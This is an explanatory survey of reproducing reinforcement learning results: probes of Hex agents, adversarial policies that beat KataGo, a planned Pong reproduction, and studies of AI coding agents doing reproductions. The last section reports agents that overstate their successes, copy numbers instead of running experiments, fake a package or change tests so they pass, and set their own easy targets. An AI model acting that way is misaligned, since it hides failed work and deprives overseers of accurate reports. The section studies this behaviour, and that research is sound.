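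They also built 100 positions per pattern in which the agent wins only if it responds correctly. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful patterns to win. It was worse at avoiding dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still played in them in 25% of the tests. The probes also detected these cells less well. Since the agent is trained only to win, it has no reason to avoid a wasted move that does not change the result.

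The probes and the behavioural tests agree, but Lovering and colleagues acknowledge they did not show that the representations cause the behaviour. They never altered the network's representation of a bridge to see whether the agent then failed to complete bridges. They also point out that an agent could pass every test of a helpful pattern by blocking the opponent whenever it is about to complete a winning chain.

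### What each tool establishes

| Tool | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | The output is sensitive to a blur in that place, but not what the network represents there or how it uses it |
| Linear probe with a control | Correlation: the network's activity contains the information |
| Behavioural test | The agent can respond correctly in the tested positions, by whatever means |
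| Change to the network's activity | Causal use, if the agent's behaviour changes as predicted |

A researcher could combine these tools to settle the question about Pong. Since the opponent normally follows the ball, a probe for the ball's height might be detecting the opponent's height instead. The researcher would have to train and test the probes on screens where the two heights differ, for example by using the opponent that stops moving. The researcher would then leave the screen unchanged and alter the network's representation of one height at a time. If the agent's paddle responded to changes in the represented height of the opponent but not of the ball, that would be strong evidence for the shortcut.

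If a change based on a probe has no effect on the agent's behaviour, the result is hard to interpret, because the probe may have detected the information in a form that the network does not use. In the Sokoban network, changes based on the probe for the agent's direction worked in at most 20.7% of cases. Changing the relevant path channels directly raised the figure to 53.2%.

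## Open rebuilds of AlphaZero and the search for positions they misplay

The Hex agents in the previous section learned by a method that DeepMind developed for Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games, and AlphaZero also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained networks, so outside programmers could not test these programs on positions of their choice and had to build their own versions.

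### How AlphaZero learns

For any position, AlphaZero's network gives a forecast v of the result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, and a probability P for each legal move. The search through possible continuations adds one new position at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

until it reaches a position it has not examined before. Here Q is the average forecast for the positions reached through that move, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves in the position. The constant c determines how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

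Suppose N is 100 and c is 1.5. Move A has Q = 0.6, P = 0.5 and 80 tries, so its score is 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69. Move B has Q = 0.5, P = 0.2 and 9 tries, so its score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the search tries B next. With c = 0.3, the scores would be 0.62 for A and 0.56 for B, and the search would try A instead. After a set number of these steps, known as visits or rollouts, the program normally plays the move it has tried most often.

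To train the network, the program plays against itself and stores the games. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(v − z)² − Σ π log P,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The result of the game is z, and π is the share of visits that the search gave each move. The first term brings the forecast closer to the result, and the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices. If the network gave a move 20% and the search spent 70% of its visits there, training raises the 20%. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search provides better examples for the network.

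### Volunteers, Facebook and KataGo

*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) argues that DeepMind had legitimate commercial reasons to withhold its code, and that its papers contained enough detail for others to build a similar system by making some assumptions. Computing power was the larger obstacle, because AlphaZero produced its training games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

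Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Go program Leela Zero, which appeared in 2017, relied on what *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) calls "a community of contributors who donate GPU time". According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, the program came without a trained network, and the volunteers had to compute one. Leela Chess Zero did the same for chess. Each volunteer's computer downloaded the current network, played games with it and sent the games to a central server. After tens of thousands of games, the organizers trained a new network and distributed it if it played better.

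Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on its own hardware. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019, *ELF OpenGo*) followed DeepMind's papers and chose values for the settings the papers left out, including the constant c. They released the code, the trained networks and 20 million self-play games.

David Wu changed AlphaZero's design to make KataGo learn more efficiently. For example, KataGo's network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board, and it receives information about ladders, a type of capture described below. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, estimates that it learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo. KataGo won 246 and 254 games in two 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. Volunteers later continued its training.

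| Program | Hardware | Time or total computation |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for training | 8 hours to match AlphaGo Zero after its first 3 days |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers | From 2017 to the final network in February 2021 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Volunteers' computers | Several months to grandmaster level; won a cup for chess programs in February 2019 |
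| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 graphics processors for self-play, 8 for training | 9 days to superhuman play, 16 days in all |
| KataGo, 2019 | Graphics processors | 513 processor-days to overtake ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo, mid-2022 | Graphics processors, partly volunteers' | At least 15,881 processor-days |

ELF OpenGo's self-play alone took about 32,000 processor-days. Its best-known result is a 20–0 record against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. A prototype from April 2018 achieved that record, but the prototype can't be reproduced because Tian and colleagues changed its code during training. They infer that the final network is also superhuman because it beats the prototype. Twenty straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, by the two-sided version of the calculation used earlier for rare behaviours.

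### Ladders and uneven progress

In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. Each time the attacker leaves the group only one empty neighbouring point, the defender extends the group to gain a second, and the attacker fills one of the two. The defender loses the whole group if the chase reaches the edge, but the group escapes if it runs into one of the defender's own stones, which may be on the far side of the board. Almost every move is forced, so beginners soon learn to work out how a ladder will end.

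Tian and colleagues tested their network on 100 ladder positions throughout training. Its play generally improved while the learning rate stayed the same, got worse after each reduction, and then recovered. Late in training, it still made mistakes with 1,600 visits per move, and fewer with 6,400. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which analyse the board through small overlapping patches, are poorly suited to ladders and memorize particular cases.

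In the games against professionals, the prototype's estimate of its chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The prototype still won every game, because the professionals could not keep the advantage they gained at these moments. A perfect record therefore doesn't rule out mistakes that many beginners would avoid.

ELF OpenGo's strength also rose and fell during training. Tian and colleagues compared networks from the whole run with one another and found a clear decline between 300,000 and 400,000 training updates. Under a common measure that rates each network only on games against its predecessor, the ratings rose almost steadily, because a network can beat its predecessor and still have lost the ability to beat older ones.

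Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. The program corrected this by sampling equal numbers of games won by Black and by White. Results against a fixed opponent still varied after the researchers lowered the learning rate. They analysed one main training run, so another seed might produce a different pattern.

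### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

An agent that trains only against itself may never meet an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent for KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first version 2022). Their adversary starts with random weights and plays against a "victim", a copy of KataGo that doesn't learn. The adversary trains only on its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

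The adversary also searches differently from AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search predicts the opponent's moves with its own network, while the adversary's search predicts KataGo's moves with KataGo's network. The adversary therefore needs to run that network on positions of its choice, but it doesn't need access to the weights.

A random player would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn little, so the adversary first trained against weak early versions. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. Later, the researchers required a win rate of 75% and gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

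The first adversary exploited the rules for ending a game. It got KataGo to pass early, then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would remove the adversary's hopeless stones before counting, but the computer rules that KataGo trained under count them as alive, so KataGo lost most of its territory. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

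Wang and colleagues tested whether passing was the cause by prohibiting KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The ban also created a new weakness, because in some positions every move loses stones, so a player should pass.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected KataGo, and it found a weakness unrelated to passing. This adversary places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround them with a ring of its own stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before.

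The adversary also beat KataGo without the passing ban, even when KataGo searched far more than the roughly 128 visits it needs for superhuman play:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits it needs more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits were enough for it to find a winning move. The adversary learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

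The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player in general. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server and ranked at about the level of a novice. A novice on the research team also beat it.

### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against two other rebuilds without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%, 95% interval about 3% to 12%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%, 95% interval about 1% to 8%). These rates are low, but a novice would normally have almost no chance against either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo.

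Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, then learned the plan from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot available on KGS at the time. He also won when the bot began with nine extra stones, an advantage that would virtually guarantee a win for a human professional. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

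According to Wang and colleagues, other people have since reproduced the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The human games are better evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's few wins, because the player deliberately set up the same kind of ring each time. They also show that the exploit is a general plan rather than a memorized sequence of moves.

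### Three attempted defences

Wu began to train KataGo against the attack in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that already had a ring on the board. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. But after more training against that version, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. Someone who tested the defence only against the original adversary would have concluded that it worked.

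Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary alternately for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. For each defence, they trained new adversaries, and these won by capturing rings:

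| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

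Different adversaries produced the 65% and 75% results, so the rise does not show that KataGo's defence became worse. Finding the vision transformer's weakness took a lot of computation compared with the transformer's own short training, but most of that computation went into the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took less computation than training the transformer.

Another adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits without capturing a ring. It lured KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevented it from recapturing. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input. The attack succeeded less often when KataGo searched more.

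The nine rounds did provide some protection. A newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defended program was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it started from. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, which limited how many attacks the program could learn from.

Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. The vision transformer's vulnerability makes this less likely to be the main cause, although a deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that plays only against a copy with the same weakness gets little feedback that would correct its judgement of rings. But KataGo remained vulnerable after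 training on many positions with rings, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation.

The newest KataGo network in this study dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether the 2025 and 2026 versions are still vulnerable. To find out, researchers would have to train a new adversary against each version, because a test against an old adversary would not be conclusive.

### Connect Four and Chomp: checking every move

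In Go, nobody can compute the best move in every position, so researchers need an adversary or an expert to find mistakes. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, avoided this by training AlphaZero-style agents on games that a computer can solve exactly. One was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column. A solver, or "oracle", gave the exact value of every possible move.

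The researchers trained the standard agent with three seeds and had it play 60 games against itself. The oracle rated 1,700 of its 2,165 moves (78.5%) as best, but every game contained at least one mistake. On average, the first mistake came at about the second move. The agent found a best move in 33 of the 56 positions (59%) that the researchers reached by random play. Self-play games therefore overstated how well it handles the game as a whole.

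Some of these mistakes may not affect the result. The oracle gives a quick win a higher value than a slow one, so a move that still forces a win, but more slowly, would count as a mistake. The 78.5% therefore probably understates how often the agent preserved the correct result. However, the researchers also show a game in which the value switched repeatedly between a win, a draw and a loss, so some mistakes did change the result under perfect play.

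Kong and colleagues also trained agents on Chomp, in which players take turns removing squares from a rectangular grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. On square boards, the standard agent played every winning turn correctly in the games they examined. On a 10-by-11 board, it chose a best move only 47% of the time. When they added the oracle's answers to the training, the agent made no mistakes in 60 games on that board, so the network was evidently able to learn good play that it had not learned through self-play. In Connect Four, adding the oracle's answers raised agreement with the oracle only to 85%, and still no game was perfect.

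### Would any strong player lose to such an opponent?

Any imperfect player must lose to some opponent, so one could object that the attack on KataGo proves little. The adversary also played about a million games against KataGo and could query its network, while KataGo was not updated in response to its losses. Nobody has tested a human professional under these unusual conditions, so there is no direct comparison with people.

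The objection is correct that an adversary's success alone is little evidence of a weakness. An exact copy of KataGo would win half of its games against KataGo without exposing any weakness, and a stronger program would win more. Tseng and colleagues therefore also consider how much computation an attack needs and whether a person would have made the same mistake. Training the original adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo by Wang and colleagues' estimate, or 10% by that of Tseng and colleagues, who put KataGo's total higher.

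The human games are harder to reconcile with the objection. Pelrine could not consult the bot's network or play a million games against it, yet he won with a plan he had learned from game records. He was an expert, so his results do not show that any amateur can carry out the attack. But according to Tseng and colleagues, amateurs would defend against it virtually every time, simply by capturing the stones inside the ring. It is unsurprising that some opponent can beat KataGo, but the objection does not explain why a program far stronger than any professional misses a threat that amateurs can see.

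### What the rebuilds suggest about DeepMind's programs

The original AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may well have been vulnerable to attacks with rings too. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer all learned through self-play with tree search, and all of them lost to these attacks. DeepMind's researchers had noticed that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, so the originals and the rebuilds shared at least one weakness.

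The rebuilds are not fully independent evidence, however. Leela Zero learned partly from games played by ELF OpenGo's networks, according to the KataGo paper, so the two may share a weakness. The vision transformer is more independent because it learned only from its own games. The inference is weaker for the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, since that program also learned from human games. Weaknesses can also differ in detail. The adversary that beat the 2022 version of KataGo did poorly against an early version of the same program, so it might have needed further training to beat AlphaZero.

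The closest available test comes from researchers, including two of AlphaZero's developers, who had access to DeepMind's original code. Wang and colleagues report that they retrained AlphaZero, checked that its strength matched the original, and trained an opponent against it. The opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it used 800 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero's level at 800 visits was somewhere between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above that of the best.

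This is strong evidence that AlphaZero's training method produces exploitable players, but the win rates do not show whether the opponent used rings. If DeepMind still has the original networks, its researchers could find out by testing the networks on the positions that KataGo misplayed.

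## Designing a reproduction that tests behaviour as well as score

Only DeepMind can test its original AlphaZero networks, but a small team can reproduce a simpler agent and look for a particular weakness in it. The proposed design below does this for PPO on the Atari game Pong, in the order a team would have to make its decisions.

### Claim, intended behaviour and method

The team first writes down what it wants to reproduce, as Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) did for *RECLAIM*, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce 100 machine learning papers. For each paper, they chose the published experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim. Before any agent started work, they recorded the settings, the measure, the published value and the result that would count as success.

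For Pong, the claim comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, whose PPO agents fell from 18 points to −15 against the opponent that freezes while the ball approaches, possibly because they judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The intended behaviour is to move the paddle to where the ball will arrive, wherever the opponent is. The team should write this down before it sees any agent play, because people who have watched an agent win can easily describe whatever it did as intended.

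Next, the team chooses whether to rerun the training or rebuild it. The original researchers trained their PPO agents with CleanRL and released the code that alters the games, so the team can rerun the training with new seeds and re-evaluate the agents against the frozen opponent. A rebuild with a different PPO implementation would test whether the agents' reliance on the opponent depends on CleanRL's version. The rebuild should come second, because a rebuilt agent that ignored the opponent would be hard to interpret if nobody had yet reproduced the original result with CleanRL.

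### Settings and the criterion for a match

The published agents trained for 200 million frames, made a decision every four frames, and used sticky actions with a probability of 25%. The team copies these settings and records the exact version of every library, along with a hash of the game file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. The team also checks that the emulator and the training code do not both skip frames.

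The team should report its score as an interquartile mean, as the original study did. A reasonable criterion is a score of at least 15 in the normal game, which allows a shortfall of three points. An earlier study by the same group reported 16.0 for PPO. For the behaviour, the criterion could be a score below zero against the frozen opponent, meaning that the agents lose more points than they win.

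The team also decides in advance how to read each combination of results:

| Normal game | Frozen opponent | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | Below 0 | Both published results reproduced; the cause is still open |
| 15 or more | 0 or more | Score reproduced, collapse not reproduced |
| Below 15 | Any score | Training not reproduced; no conclusion yet about the published agents |

Publishing the plan makes it harder to adjust these rules later. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), which tests language models on a new strategy game, links all five versions of its plan to saved states of the public code, so readers can see what changed. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) provides a hash of its plan, which lets readers confirm that they have the same file. The paper concedes that readers cannot independently check when the plan was frozen. Evidence of the date has to come from outside the team,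 for example from a public registry.

### Seeds and cost

If one seed in five produces a behaviour, training 14 seeds gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the earlier calculation for rare behaviours. If all 14 agents rely on the opponent, then by the same calculation at least 81% of seeds probably lead to this reliance. The team also trains 14 agents against the frozen opponent from the start, to confirm that PPO can learn to play well against it.

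The cost depends mainly on training speed. If one graphics processor handles 2,000 decisions a second, including the play and the network updates, an agent that trains for 200 million frames makes 50 million decisions in about 6.9 hours. The 28 agents then need about 194 hours. Salunkhe and colleagues use a price of $2 an hour for an H100, a powerful Nvidia processor, which would bring the total to about $390. At 500 decisions a second, it would be about $1,560. The speed is an assumption, so the team should measure it in a short trial before committing to a budget.

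A trial run of 10 million frames would take about 21 minutes and cost less than a dollar. PPO can play Pong well by then, so if the agent still loses nearly every point, there is probably a fault. The researchers' time will probably cost far more than the computing, as it did in Matthew Rahtz's rebuild.

### Checks before training

The team starts with a random agent, which should score about −20.6 in both versions of the game. It then checks the small greyscale images that the network receives, because the ball in Pong is only a few pixels in size and careless shrinking of the screen could make it disappear from some frames. An agent trained on such images could well learn to track the opponent instead. The team would then reproduce the published behaviour, but the cause would be its own image processing.

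PPO allows a simple check of the update code. Before the first change to the network, the new and old probabilities of every action are identical, so their ratio must be exactly 1. Any other value points to an error, such as processing the stored images differently during the update than during play. The team should also reread the code several times, since OpenAI found most of the bugs described in its post on DQN that way.

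Two hand-written players can test the altered game. One reads the ball's height from the console's memory and moves its paddle towards it, and the other follows the opponent's paddle in the same way. The player that follows the ball should do about equally well in both versions, while the one that follows the opponent should do much worse when the opponent is frozen. If the ball-following player also fails against the frozen opponent, the alteration has broken something in the game, and a trained agent's failure there would not show what the agent had learned.

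### What to record and which games to watch

For every game, the program saves everything needed for an exact replay, along with the network's chosen actions and the console's 128 bytes of memory at each frame. A game of 10,000 frames takes 1.28 megabytes, not counting the actions and rewards. At that length, fourteen agents playing 30 games in each of the two versions produce 840 games, or about 1.1 gigabytes. The team doesn't need to store the images, because it can recreate them by replaying the actions.

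Each time the ball reaches the agent's side, the program also records the heights of the ball and both paddles, and whether the agent hit the ball. The team can later use these records to find out things they couldn't tell from the score, such as whether an agent misses mainly when the ball and the opponent are far apart.

Pong scores can't exceed 21, so an exploit may not stand out in the score. Game length is often more informative, because very long rallies could mean the agent has found a repeating pattern of shots. The team should watch each agent's longest game, its highest- and lowest-scoring games, and five games drawn at random. The random games help viewers judge whether odd behaviour in the other games is typical.

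### Testing the explanations for the Pong collapse

A low score against the frozen opponent does not show why the agent fails. To find out, the team fits a line to the recorded heights at the moment the ball arrives:

agent's paddle = a + b × ball + c × opponent.

The coefficient b measures how much the agent's paddle moves with the ball, and c measures how much it moves with the opponent. The constant a allows for an agent that habitually hits the ball with one end of its paddle.

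This calculation can separate the two influences when the opponent is frozen, but not in the normal game, where the opponent is usually level with the ball. In the earlier example, where the ball arrives at 160 and the opponent has frozen at 100, an agent that gives the two positions equal weight would wait at 130 and probably miss.

However, the frozen opponent stands where it last hit the ball, so its height is related to the ball's subsequent path. The team can remove this connection by writing to memory as before, this time setting the opponent to a random height whenever the ball turns towards the agent. If raising the opponent by 40 units also raises the agent's paddle by about 40, the opponent's position must be influencing the agent, because nothing else on the screen has changed.

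| Explanation | b | c | Hand-written player that follows the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the ball | Near 1 | Near 0 | Plays well |
| The agent relies on the opponent | Near 0 | Near 1 | Plays well |
| The unfamiliar screen confuses the network | Near 0 | Near 0 | Plays well |
| The altered game is faulty | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Plays badly |

Real values will be less tidy, partly because a paddle can hit the ball without being exactly level with it. The two hand-written players show what values to expect from pure strategies. The team should calculate b and c separately for each agent and report how many of the 14 fit each row, because an average c of 0.5 could mean that every agent uses both cues or that half of the agents use only one.

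The random heights also make the screen less familiar, since the opponent's paddle suddenly jumps. That could disrupt the play of a network that can handle the frozen opponent, so the team reports both tests, even if their results differ.

### Symptoms and deciding tests

Other games call for other interventions, but a few symptoms come up repeatedly. Each has at least one harmless or technical explanation that a team should test before it calls the behaviour learned:

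| Symptom | Possible causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Score far above the published one | Longer time limit, exploit, misread score | Apply the original limit, then compare the reported rewards with the score on screen |
| Agent stands still | Start button not pressed, faulty reward, learned stalling | Press the button automatically and log the reward at every step |
| One seed scores far above the rest | Rare exploit, lucky test games | Replay the saved agent many times and watch the play |
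| Score collapses after a harmless change | Shortcut, unfamiliar screen, faulty alteration | Vary one cue at random and measure the agent's response; run a hand-written player |
| Rebuild scores too low | Missing detail, new bug, different machine | Run the original code on the same machine |

### How investigators mislead themselves

A team that publishes its strangest video of an agent's behaviour should also publish a random sample of games and state how many agents and games showed that behaviour.

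Descriptions need the same care. If c is near 1, the evidence supports saying that the agent's paddle follows the opponent's, but not that the agent "cheats" or "doesn't bother to look at the ball". Those phrases imply that the agent had an alternative and rejected it, which paddle heights cannot show. People easily make this mistake. The "lazy enemy", for example, is called lazy even though it stands still because a program keeps overwriting its position.

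Many teams look for bugs while the score is too low and stop as soon as it matches the published one. Errors that raise the score are therefore more likely to remain than errors that lower it. To avoid this bias, the team should run every planned test, whatever the score.

A failed reproduction does not necessarily refute the original, as a public challenge in 2026 illustrates. From 15 July to 2 August, participants in the challenge, run by ICML 2026 Agent Repro (2026), used coding agents to check papers from ICML, a machine learning conference. They published logbooks of their experiments, simplifications and failures, which a language model judged. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants examined 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of them, and 23% had at least one falsified or contested claim. Independent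 teams obtained conflicting results for 242 papers.

A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, looked into these conflicts and counted 405 claims with both verdicts. In one case, a mathematical statement covered values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. One participant tested exactly 2/3 and found that the statement failed. Another tested values from 0.1 to 0.5, where it held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. Both verdicts fitted the evidence in the logbooks, but the first concerned the endpoint and the second concerned values below it.

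"Falsified" can also mean something much narrower than readers assume. One *Falsification logbook* rejected all six claims of a paper on reasoning in language models without running a model. It only recalculated figures from the paper's tables and found, for example, a drop of about 35% where the text gave 45%. Such an error is worth correcting, but it doesn't show that the experiment would fail if repeated. A logbook from the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* tested a language model on five maths problems instead of repeating a paper's experiments on detecting deception. No result from this test could have counted for or against that paper's main claims.

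If the 14 Pong agents score only 5 in the normal game, the team should report that its attempt did not reach the published score under the listed settings. It should publish that result, along with the tests it planned but could not run, because the next team may otherwise spend months on the same problem.

### Checking an old result before extending it

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) followed this advice unusually closely. Gumaan had earlier studied small language models that repair programs or use software tools. When an attempt fails, the surrounding software usually adds the failed action and an error message to the model's input and prompts it to try again. He found that this record can make the model more likely to repeat the mistake. In October 2026, he tested whether the same happens in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello.

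His measure G is the failed action's log probability before the record minus its log probability after it. A negative G means the record makes the failed action more likely. In the earlier study, the smallest model had an average G of −23.92, which corresponds to the failed action becoming about 24 billion times more likely. Such a large increase is possible because the exact text of a long command is extremely improbable to begin with.

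Before testing any game, Gumaan copied the old code unchanged and used a program to check every file's hash against the original. He then ran the 100 old test items through his new program on the original laptop. G was again −23.92, and no stored log-probability differed by more than 0.000095. He also ran the old code separately on that laptop so that, if the results had differed, he could have told whether the cause was a change in the laptop's software or a mistake in the new program. Finally, he repeated the test on the graphics processor he planned to use for the games, and the largest difference was 0.00035, within the limit of 0.01 he had set.

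The new experiments changed the meaning of the old result. As in the earlier study, Gumaan had created most of the failed moves by altering correct ones, so that every model was tested on the same fixed items. Across eight models, the record made these moves more likely, with a G of −1.38 per token (a word or piece of a word). But when he used mistakes the models themselves were likely to make, the record made them less likely, with a G of +1.34. The model had given nearly half of the fixed items a probability below 1%. Such items mostly measure whether the record introduces a mistake the model would not otherwise have made.

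The exact match of −23.92 could not have revealed this, since both runs used the same kind of item, but it did rule out a faulty copy of the code as the reason for the new finding. The check is also limited as a reproduction because the same person designed both studies and may have carried over the same assumptions. Gumaan reports that he lacked the computing time to train models on the games or to test larger ones, and that the free service he used cut off access before he could run a second, larger session.

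### What AI coding agents change

A team could give much of the Pong project to an AI coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. Benchmarks show rapid progress on such work but frequent failures. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 ICML papers without the original code and earn credit for many small parts of each task. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page now lists only one model, Kimi K2.5, at 63.5%, so it doesn't show how well the strongest agents do. Because agents earn partial credit, this score doesn't mean that the agent reproduced 63.5% of the papers.

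Salunkhe and colleagues use a stricter measure, since an agent has to obtain the chosen result within a set tolerance. They ran four agents once on each of their 100 papers:

| What the original researchers released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained network | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained network | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The Pong project belongs in the second row if the team has to retrain the agents. Unsuccessful attempts used on average only 29% of their allowed computing time, so more time would probably not have helped much. The most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so these rates are not an upper limit for current agents.

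Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a harder task. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 for use of the model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents never saw the original papers, so they were not reproducing them, but one of their weaknesses would matter in the Pong project. They gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests, and a similar agent might conclude from a few games that the opponent's paddle has no influence.

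Agents' own reports of success are also unreliable. In Salunkhe and colleagues' tests, agents reported 128 successful reproductions, but a separate language model that checked the logs and outputs confirmed 73. In nine runs, the main failure was that the agent repeated a number from the released files instead of obtaining it from an experiment.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, provides more direct evidence that an agent may game the criterion for success. It gave agents software that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain, so the tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests. With one system, the tests passed in all 16 runs without a rule against faking, and in 15 of 24 runs with one. In a simpler system with a direct rule against faking and a clear way to stop and report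 the problem, none of the 16 runs involved faking. Preliminary experiments in *BAITBENCH* (2026) also suggest that strict instructions and limits on an agent's freedom reduce cheating, although the researchers did not repeat them across many agents or runs.

Not every agent cheats when it has the chance. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no significant case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting results. The agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support. But the task had no numerical target, so it gave them less incentive to cheat than an instruction to score 18 in Pong would.

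An agent with that instruction could turn off sticky actions, report only its best seeds, or write its own easy version of Pong if it failed to install the emulator. To prevent this, the team should keep the test program and the game file out of the agent's reach and run the final tests itself. It should also tell the agent that "not reproduced" is an acceptable result.

The team should also set the criterion itself. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had coding agents replicate four papers three times each. The agents met all 158 targets, but they had chosen the targets and the acceptance rules themselves, and these differed between runs on the same paper. An agent with the same freedom in the Pong project might list only the score of 18 as a target and leave out the frozen opponent.
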